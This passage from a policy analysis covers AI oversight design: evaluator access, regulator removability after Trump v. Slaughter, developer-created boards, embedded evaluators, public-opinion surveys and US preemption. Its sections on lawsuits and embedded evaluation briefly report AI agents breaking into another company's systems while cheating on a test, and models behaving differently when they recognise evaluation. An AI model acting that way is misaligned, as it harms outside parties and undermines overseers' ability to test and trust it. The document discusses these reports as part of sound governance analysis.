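Overseers could use sources of information that the company does not control. Members of the public could report incidents directly, which would help expose gaps in what companies report about themselves. Researchers could have a right to request information from companies, as under freedom of information laws, with random audits of how companies handle the requests. Auditors could publish their reports, including their methods, and companies could ask for redactions only on limited grounds.

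Every additional person who reads sensitive material could leak it, and a description of a model's weaknesses is useful to attackers. A company can reduce this risk by letting vetted evaluators read the material on site. A report that relies only on the developer's documents, or does not list what the evaluators could not check, suggests that they did not have enough access.

Even with full access, people tire of watching systems that rarely fail, and they tend to trust automated results too much. A regulator can measure the effect by planting known faults in a system and counting how many its inspectors find.

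### The case for being able to dismiss overseers

The opposing worry is that an oversight body nobody can remove would be unaccountable. Cohen and Suzor describe how Travis Kalanick, a co-founder and chief executive of Uber, held shares with extra votes and controlled three board seats. Uber had many scandals before its board reduced his control in 2017. Members of an AI commission with life tenure and a guaranteed income would be at least as secure as Kalanick was, and they would have little reason to listen to critics.

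Accountability was also the main issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members with seven-year terms. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This made the FTC a non-majoritarian body, meaning that it had decision-making power although voters did not elect its members and elected politicians could not dismiss them at will. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

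On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that he could. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to one person, so everyone else who uses it acts as the president's deputy. He argued that voters can hold these deputies to account only through the president, who cannot answer for deputies he cannot dismiss. The Court added that agencies free of presidential control often just become more subservient to Congress.

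The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) described it as a major gain in presidential control over bodies that used to act as a check. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the constitution's text, its history and 140 years of practice all allowed Congress to limit such dismissals.

Roberts's argument is strongest where voters can see what the president did. If he dismisses a regulator the day before she would have blocked a dangerous model, they know whom to blame. But they have to judge everything he has done with a single vote, and they can't vote on him again if he is in his second term. According to the ABA Journal, the dismissals were part of a broader campaign to install loyalists in place of agency leaders the president regarded as liberal. Commissioners who expect to be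 replaced may change their decisions without anyone having to dismiss them, and voters would not see the president's influence.

An overseer can be independent of one actor and accountable to others. A regulator that a president cannot dismiss for its opinions may still have to publish its reasons, defend them in court and stop work if the legislature repeals its statute. Such a regulator does answer to others, though these duties do not give voters the direct control that Roberts wants.

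### An American AI regulator after Trump v. Slaughter

A federal AI regulator that wrote binding rules, investigated developers and fined them would do much the same work as the FTC, so its leaders would almost certainly be removable at will. In the hypothetical AI dispute, if the regulator refused to permit the model's release, the president could dismiss the members who voted against it and wait for a new vote with their replacements. He would not need a legal power to overrule the regulator.

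The FTC has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Under the ruling, the president can now dismiss any commissioner whose view of that inquiry he dislikes.

Congress cannot count on the Court to give an AI regulator the exception it made for the Federal Reserve. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains a second decision from the same day, *Trump v. Cook*. The Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her case continued. Roberts relied on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to two early national banks whose founders had kept them out of presidential control, a history that no AI regulator has.

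*Cook* is still useful to people designing oversight bodies elsewhere because it sets out what protection from dismissal can require. Cause for removal must mean that the official is unfit for the post, not that someone wants a more agreeable replacement. The official must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. American states could write the same terms into their own laws, since *Slaughter* concerns only the federal executive.

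The Court also left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power. A testing institute that published its findings but could not write rules or punish anyone would have a better chance of qualifying than a regulator. That is another reason to separate testing from permitting, though Paul, Weiss expects litigation over which agencies the ruling covers. The Court did not settle whether the ruling extends to the wider civil service either, so the institute's staff might be no better protected than its director.

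Congress may also become less willing to delegate. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much rulemaking power if it had known that presidents could direct how agencies used that power. If future courts or Congresses act on that doubt, more of the details of AI regulation will have to go into statutes, which are slow to change.

### Boards and trusts that developers set up

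Companies have also created their own overseers. For each one, a reviewer should ask who appoints, removes, pays and informs its members, and who gave it a public mandate.

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, who soon returned. The directors did not depend on shareholders for their seats, but they could not run the company without its staff and investors. Cohen and Suzor conclude that employees and financial partners, particularly Microsoft, were the stronger check. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal mainly to a breakdown in trust.

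OpenAI replaced that structure in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, now appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and can remove them. The foundation held only about 26 percent of the shares at the time, so its control rests on special voting rights. Its safety committee can require the company to halt a release. At the start, however, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the overseers had little independence from the company.

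The public has a small part in this arrangement through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law. They negotiated conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead. Their mandate covers whether the foundation keeps to its charitable purpose, but not AI policy in general.

These officials can also go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Such a lawsuit comes after the harm, but it does not require the company's consent.

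Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, and over time a majority. The trustees can have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic chose the first trustees.

The trustees can change the trust by agreement with the board or the shareholders, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. This addresses the concern that nobody could remove the trustees, but it gives final control to investors, whose interests the trust exists to balance. No public authority appointed the trustees or can remove them for neglecting the public, so their mandate comes from the company and its founding documents.

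Meta's Oversight Board has better protection and a narrower job. Meta put $130 million into a trust for it in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so Meta's managers cannot simply cut its budget when they dislike a ruling. The company picked the first four co-chairs, then chose the other early members with them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about a post.

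The board is independent only on the questions Meta gave it. Meta has to follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised Meta for acting hastily, but had no power to do more. Neither users nor any legislature authorised the board.

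### Evaluators who work inside the developers

Outside evaluators don't work for the company whose models they test, which should make them more independent than its own staff. Until recently they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, some of the risk comes from the company's own procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which checks whether models deceive their developers, was preparing to do embedded evaluations itself and so had an interest in the conclusion. The Hugging Face break-in still supports the argument, because OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on one of the company's own tests at the time.

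In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started work. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo and two other organisations.

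The terms for METR at Anthropic, described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, differ a good deal from those for Apollo at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give most of the Apollo terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the rules on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

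| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Material that is sensitive, protected by intellectual property or technically hard to provide |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo can suggest names |
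| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence |
| If the company holds something back | METR can say publicly that the redactions go too far | Apollo can explain how the gap limits its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against reports based on a misunderstanding, but it gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to reveal an undocumented problem. However, OpenAI cannot withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement.

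Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. He is right, because under the programme's terms OpenAI gives assessors what it thinks each evaluation needs. This makes them less likely than employees to come across a problem they were not looking for.

The other agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

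The developers chose all of these evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules. These may reduce conflicts of interest, but OpenAI still chooses the evaluators.

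Evaluators differ in whether developers pay them. METR accepts no money for risk assessments, but developers have given it access and free use of their models, and it would struggle to do the work without this support. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

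Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A written rule that states which conversations with evaluators the company allows, and protects employees who follow it, would help evaluators more than access to another database.

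METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them, which no single developer can do. But anything it tends to overlook will go unnoticed at both. A second evaluator with different methods would be most valuable where it repeats some of METR's work.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions about development. Evaluators can publish a bad result, but publication alone does not stop a release. A statute could require written answers to serious warnings, or add a delaying veto like the one suggested for the testing institute.

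### Audits required by law

A developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement. The annual audit duty in Illinois' Senate Bill 315 addresses that weakness, because a company subject to it cannot skip the audit after a bad year. The registry of AI auditors in California's Assembly Bill 1405 addresses a different problem, which is that outsiders would struggle to judge an auditor's independence without knowing who the auditor is.

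An auditor that the developer chooses, pays and can replace the following year has a reason to be lenient, even if audits are required annually and auditors are listed in a registry. A registry helps more if the state checks competence and conflicts of interest before listing auditors and can remove those who do poor work. Annual audits also cannot replace on-site evaluators, because a developer can train and release a faulty model between audits.

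American financial auditing has a workable way to separate paying auditors from choosing them. Under a law Congress passed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, listed companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors choose them rather than managers doing so. The lead partner must change every five years, and a separate board inspects the audit firms' work. For AI, the inspecting body could also read the passages a developer removed from the published report and check whether security required removing them.

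## Finding out which overseers the public accepts

Even when an oversight body has a sound mandate, clear rules for disagreement and strong protection from dismissal, the people who live under it may not believe it has the right to decide. Researchers study this belief mainly with surveys. Some surveys ask people whom they trust, and others ask them to choose between ways of regulating AI. The two kinds of survey can give opposite results even when the same people answer both.

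### How a conjoint experiment works

Pollsters usually ask about trust in one body at a time, so a respondent can say they trust independent experts, a federal agency and a technology company. The answers show each body's reputation, but not what people would give up to have that body in charge.

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees two invented proposals side by side and picks one. For example, the first might have government authorities write national rules to protect people's safety, and the second might have technology firms write international rules to promote innovation. Someone who picks the first may care about safety, government authority or national control, and researchers cannot tell which from a single answer.

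The researchers therefore choose each proposal's features at random and repeat the exercise with thousands of people. On average, the government proposals then have the same mix of other features as the company proposals. If people pick the government proposals more often, it must be because the government writes the rules.

The result is an average effect, so it doesn't measure how many people prefer government rules. Suppose that 40 percent of people always pick government rules over company rules, and the other 60 percent pick government rules 45 percent of the time. Government rules would win 67 percent of these comparisons, even though most people lean towards company rules.

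### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in purpose (safety or innovation), who developed the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international).

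Across all countries, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety. Government authority and international rules each added 2.9 points. The two proposals in a pair had the same kind of rule-maker about 43 percent of the time, which dilutes the average. When a government proposal was paired with a company proposal, people picked the government one roughly 52 or 53 percent of the time.

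People cared far more about the purpose of the rules than about who wrote them. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that people would choose national safety rules written by companies about 53 percent of the time, and national innovation rules written by governments about 44 percent of the time.

The table shows the effects by country in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks an effect too small to tell apart from chance.

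| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private rule-makers where the state is less able to govern complex technology, which might explain the result in Brazil. They also note that the two countries without a preference for international rules, China and the United States, are the two leading AI powers. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

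They conclude that, of the major powers' approaches to AI, the American one fits public preferences least. For American respondents, that conclusion rests almost entirely on safety, because their preference for government over companies was small and they had no clear preference about international rules.

Preferences also depended on what the AI was used for. People had no clear preference between government and companies as overseers of AI in the workplace, but favoured government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare. None of these cases involves releasing a new general-purpose model, so the results are only a rough guide to the hypothetical AI dispute.

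The average may also overstate the preference for government. Compared with the first set of questions a person answered, the preference was 4 points stronger in the second set and 2.9 points stronger in the third. That implies a preference of less than one point in the first set, so some people may have formed their view while taking the survey.

Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The estimated average was about 4.8 for the most popular combination and 4.5 for the least popular, both above the midpoint of 4. Public opinion may therefore leave a designer fairly free to choose the overseer.

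Lawmakers may misjudge which overseers the public accepts if they rely on the people they know. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured government over companies by 8.6 points more than respondents with none of these.

### Whom Americans say they trust

For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. They presented the results at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They first asked how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48 percent gave the highest score and 78 percent gave at least a 6.

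They then asked whom people would trust most to run such systems, and offered six answers:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary

The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among the other options, the two partnerships together received more than half of the choices, and private firms and the US government had moderate support.

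Americans in this survey therefore agreed much more about the need for oversight than about who should provide it. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as meaning no opinion, but some respondents who chose it may distrust every option. People without an opinion may accept whichever body the legislature chooses, while people who distrust all of them may not. A follow-up question could separate the two groups.

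The wording is a larger problem, because the question was whom people would trust to "manage and operate" the systems, which is different from overseeing them. Someone might trust a public-private partnership to run a powerful model and still want a separate body to test it.

Each extra point of importance that people gave to oversight went with 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", 12 percent higher odds of choosing the US government, and about 9 percent lower odds of choosing private firms. Support for multinational partnerships coexisted with strong national feeling. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of respondents in the same survey rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

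Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, gets a different ranking. Its *AI Governance* reports that in its 2026 poll, 71 percent trusted independent experts, 61 percent technology companies, 51 percent federal agencies and 37 percent elected officials. The poll surveyed 2,036 people online, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). The year before, Fathom asked whom people trust to "ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails", as quoted in Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025), and it describes the 2026 result in similar terms.

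Fathom has a stake in this result because it wants outside experts to have a formal role in AI oversight. It has no obvious commercial interest, since philanthropists fund it and it accepts no corporate donations. Its announcement, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, linked the poll to state bills that would create a system of independent verification.

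The label "independent experts" probably raises the score as well, since it assumes the experts' independence, which a reviewer would need to check. Many of the evaluators now working inside AI companies are experts the companies selected, and a poll that described them that way would probably find less trust.

Trust in independent experts rose from 55 to 71 percent between the two polls, in companies from 50 to 61 percent, and in federal agencies from 42 to 51 percent. Fathom sees the experts' lead as a strengthening trend. But trust in all three groups rose sharply within months, so a change in the questionnaire or the sample could partly explain the increases.

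Fathom's questions about trade-offs are more informative than its ranking. Support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when respondents were told that the United States would have to give up some control. When respondents were asked to choose, 53 percent preferred shared decision-making and 35 percent preferred leaving decisions to companies. That is some support for dividing authority, but it does not settle who should share it. Only 43 percent rated community input into AI decisions as very important, which is a modest basis for giving citizens' assemblies a large role.

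### Who should explain an AI decision

*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Big Data & Society*) reports a vignette experiment, in which people read a short invented case whose details vary at random. The 978 participants in China read about a social welfare decision that officials made with the help of AI. The researchers varied who had to account for the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials operating it) and who received the account (political leaders, experts or citizens), which made nine combinations.

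Participants saw people as more legitimate explainers of the decision than the AI system, and officials as more legitimate explainers than developers. If the same holds for the release of AI models, the regulator should explain its own decision instead of pointing to the developer's safety report. However, Chinese respondents also had by far the strongest preference for government in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, so officials might have a smaller advantage elsewhere.

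Explanations seem to matter more when a decision leaves people worse off. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three more survey experiments in China, with 1,135 participants. Accountability mattered most to perceived legitimacy when people lost something because of an AI decision, while effectiveness mattered more when they benefited. A survey that mentions no losses may therefore underestimate how much people want overseers to answer for their decisions.

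People may also care whether they can challenge a decision. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in the United Kingdom cases about tax, welfare and bail. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the description emphasised that people could not understand the AI's decisions, reverse the government's reliance on it or contest the results. The cases involved governments using AI rather than bodies overseeing it, but the results suggest that an overseer's appeal procedure could affect public acceptance as much as its name does.

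### How far wording explains the conflicts

The share of Americans who trust AI or technology companies varies widely with the question asked. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked about using technology responsibly, and Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* summarises an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans.

| Survey | What people would trust companies to do | Share who trust them |
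|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2026 | Ensure guardrails on AI | 61% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Use technology responsibly | 47% |
| Anthropic, as Futurum Group reports it | Make key decisions | 15% |

These surveys also used different samples and possibly different answer scales, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Fathom (2025) gives some idea of how much wording matters. In its polling, 42 percent trusted federal agencies on guardrails, but only 35 percent trusted the federal government to provide effective AI governance.

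Fathom's poll and Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment seem to conflict on whether the public prefers companies or government. In the poll, more Americans trusted technology companies than federal agencies or elected officials, while Americans in the experiment slightly preferred rules written by government. Lundgren and Tallberg's own data suggest this is because people can trust a company to build good products without wanting it to write its own rules. Their respondents generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, yet on average chose government rules. Even those with high trust in companies slightly preferred government authority.

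The results on international oversight conflict as well. Multinational partnerships did well in the RAND survey, but Americans in the conjoint experiment were indifferent to international rules, and support in Fathom's poll dropped once the question mentioned a loss of control. The word "partnership" suggests shared benefits rather than a loss of control, which may be why it attracted people who would object to a binding international regulator.

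Public-private partnerships show a similar gap. They were a popular choice in the RAND survey, but only 43 percent of respondents in Fathom's 2025 poll were confident that government and technology companies could regulate AI together effectively. A person can prefer a partnership to the other options listed and still doubt that it would work.

Wording could plausibly explain each of these conflicts, but comparing separate surveys cannot prove it. A researcher would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question. If 60 percent of one half trusted companies to "ensure guardrails" and 30 percent of the other half trusted them to "decide which models are safe", the wording would account for the difference.

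### Trust, competence and authority

Fathom's poll, in which 71 percent of respondents said they trust independent experts, could help persuade a legislature to give experts a role. The poll is not itself a mandate, although Fathom concludes that "the mandate is there", because those respondents did not agree on which experts, which decisions or how long the experts should serve.

Public support for expert bodies does not show that experts would do the job well. A trusted institute might miss a dangerous capability that a less popular agency would have found. Most respondents also know little about the subject. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, fewer than a quarter correctly answered three basic questions, one of which asked them to identify Anthropic as an AI company from a list of four firms. Although their preferences are good evidence of what the public wants, they are poor evidence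 of which body can test a model.

Most of these surveys also ask people to choose a single overseer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead on AI regulation, but it did not offer the option of giving each a different role. An overview of public opinion research published by Brookings finds that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own. That suggests some demand for divided oversight, but people might like it less after seeing two bodies disagree in public.

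### A survey to compare divided oversight with a single regulator

An arrangement needs acceptance most from people who dislike its decisions, so a survey should measure whether those people accept them. It could use the model from the hypothetical AI dispute and proceed as follows:

1. Respondents read about the model's benefits and risks, and say whether they would release it or hold it back.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of three versions. In the first, a single regulator tests the model and decides. In the second, an institute tests it, a regulator decides, and the two agree. In the third, the regulator overrules the institute and publishes its reasons.
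3. In each version, a random half read that the decision was to release the model, and the other half that it was to hold the model back.
4. Respondents say whether the decision should stand, whether those who made it had the right to do so, and whether they would support a law to reverse it.
5. They then read that the decision turned out badly, and answer the same questions again.

All three versions should include the same tests, published reasons, right of appeal and deadline. Otherwise, people might prefer divided oversight only because it came with more safeguards. The bodies also need plain descriptions, such as "a testing institute whose members serve fixed terms", since a label like "independent experts" would favour one side. Because dividing authority can cause delay, the researchers could randomly vary whether the decision took 30 or 90 days.

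The main comparison would be among people who received the decision they had opposed. Because the decision is random, this group would include about half of those who expressed a preference. If half of the group accepts the single regulator's decision, the researchers would need about 1,570 people from the group for each version, or roughly 9,400 respondents in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A sample of 2,000, like those in the American polls, could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

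If the public accepted a single regulator and two agreeing bodies equally, but accepted two disagreeing bodies much less, the designer should work on how the bodies explain their disagreements before adding another. If the public accepted two bodies less than a single regulator even when the two agreed, people might prefer to know who is in charge, and a single regulator whose decisions others can review might be the better design.

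Respondents have nothing at stake in an invented case, so the researchers should ask the same questions after a real decision, among people who opposed it beforehand.

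## A worked case: the president, Congress and the states in the United States

The main conflict over AI oversight in the United States is whether federal policy can displace state law. Several states have passed AI laws, Congress has passed no comprehensive one, and the president has tried to restrict state regulation without waiting for Congress. Voters elected the president, Congress and the state legislatures, so each can cite a mandate.

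### From the Senate vote to the November elections

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The clause offered no federal rules in exchange. It would also have affected laws that reach well beyond AI developers. A Senate Commerce Committee document lists, among the laws the clause would have blocked, a 2023 Washington State law that lets election candidates sue over undisclosed deepfakes of themselves. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

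President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, an instruction to federal agencies, on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. Taft, a law firm, explains in *Executive Order 14365* that the order did not overturn any state law.

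The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. By May, Commerce's list and related steps at two other agencies had stalled, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. On 20 March the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress could enact.

The administration also pressured individual states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate after clearing a House committee without dissent.

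Colorado had passed a much broader AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which relies mainly on notices to the public, on 14 May 2026. The suits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's leaders were already considering revisions in September 2025, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) adds that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law.

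On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The White House relied on voluntary arrangements for its own oversight of developers. In June Trump signed an order under which developers may let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed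 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Neither the accord nor the appointment created a legal duty for developers.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new majorities take over in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto until January 2029.

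### Testing the claims

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) opens with the president's claim to act "By the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws". That authority lets him instruct federal agencies, including telling them to sue, but it does not let him cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, made this argument in an op-ed four days after Trump signed the order. Some supporters of preemption agree. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), said the authority to preempt lies with Congress.

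Trump's 2024 victory does not fill the gap. On Dahl's account, it gave him the right to try to get his policy adopted by constitutional means. He used that right when he sent Congress the March framework. But the Senate, including almost every member of his party, had already rejected a proposal that would have broadly banned state laws without setting federal rules.

That Senate vote is also a limited mandate, because senators opposed one clause and did not necessarily want states to regulate AI indefinitely. Members of both parties later proposed narrower forms of preemption.

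Democrats can cite a more recent election. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy", because more than half of those in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This is better evidence than most winners have, since pollsters asked voters about their reasons. But the question combined AI with data centres, and someone worried about a data centre's water use may have no opinion on model testing. The answer also does not show which policy the voter wanted. A post-election analysis in the National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. This suggests the direction voters favour, but not whether they want Washington or the states to write the rules.

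The new majority has not agreed on a policy either. Democratic proposals range from technical standards to federal charters for AI companies, like those for banks. When Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft AI bill in June, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

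The FTC's mandate comes from the statutes it enforces. Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law even if Congress never said so. However, a policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and courts make the final ruling. The vote is also weak evidence of impartiality, because the president had already removed the commission's two Democrats, as *Trump v. Slaughter* allowed.

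State legislators say they acted because Congress did not. "These are laboratories of democracy," Fiefia said on a December panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Utah's voters authorised him to make law for Utah. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, but that result does not prove support for his AI bill, just as Trump's victory does not prove support for the executive order. State laws can also affect people who cannot vote in the state. This is mostly not the case for rules on how employers use AI, but rules on how companies train models affect customers across the country.

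The companies that signed the accord have no public mandate, and the president could not give them one by signing it too. The accord also gives him no power to fine a company that breaks its promises, though he can praise those that keep them.

### Floor and ceiling preemption in the FRONTIER Act

Congress has the clearest authority to settle the dispute, because valid federal statutes override conflicting state law. It can set either a minimum standard that states may exceed (a federal floor) or a standard that they may not exceed (a federal ceiling).

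The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June draft, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the bill would work. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties grow with the company:

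- Every such developer publishes a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and reports serious safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also publishes a safety plan and has an annual audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending also hires a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety work continuously.

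Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the section covers existing state laws, but Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law it is meant to displace.

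On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a floor. The full text was still unpublished ten days later. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without him.

The two versions differ, for example, on incident reporting. The bill as introduced gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The table applies each kind of preemption to four hypothetical state rules.

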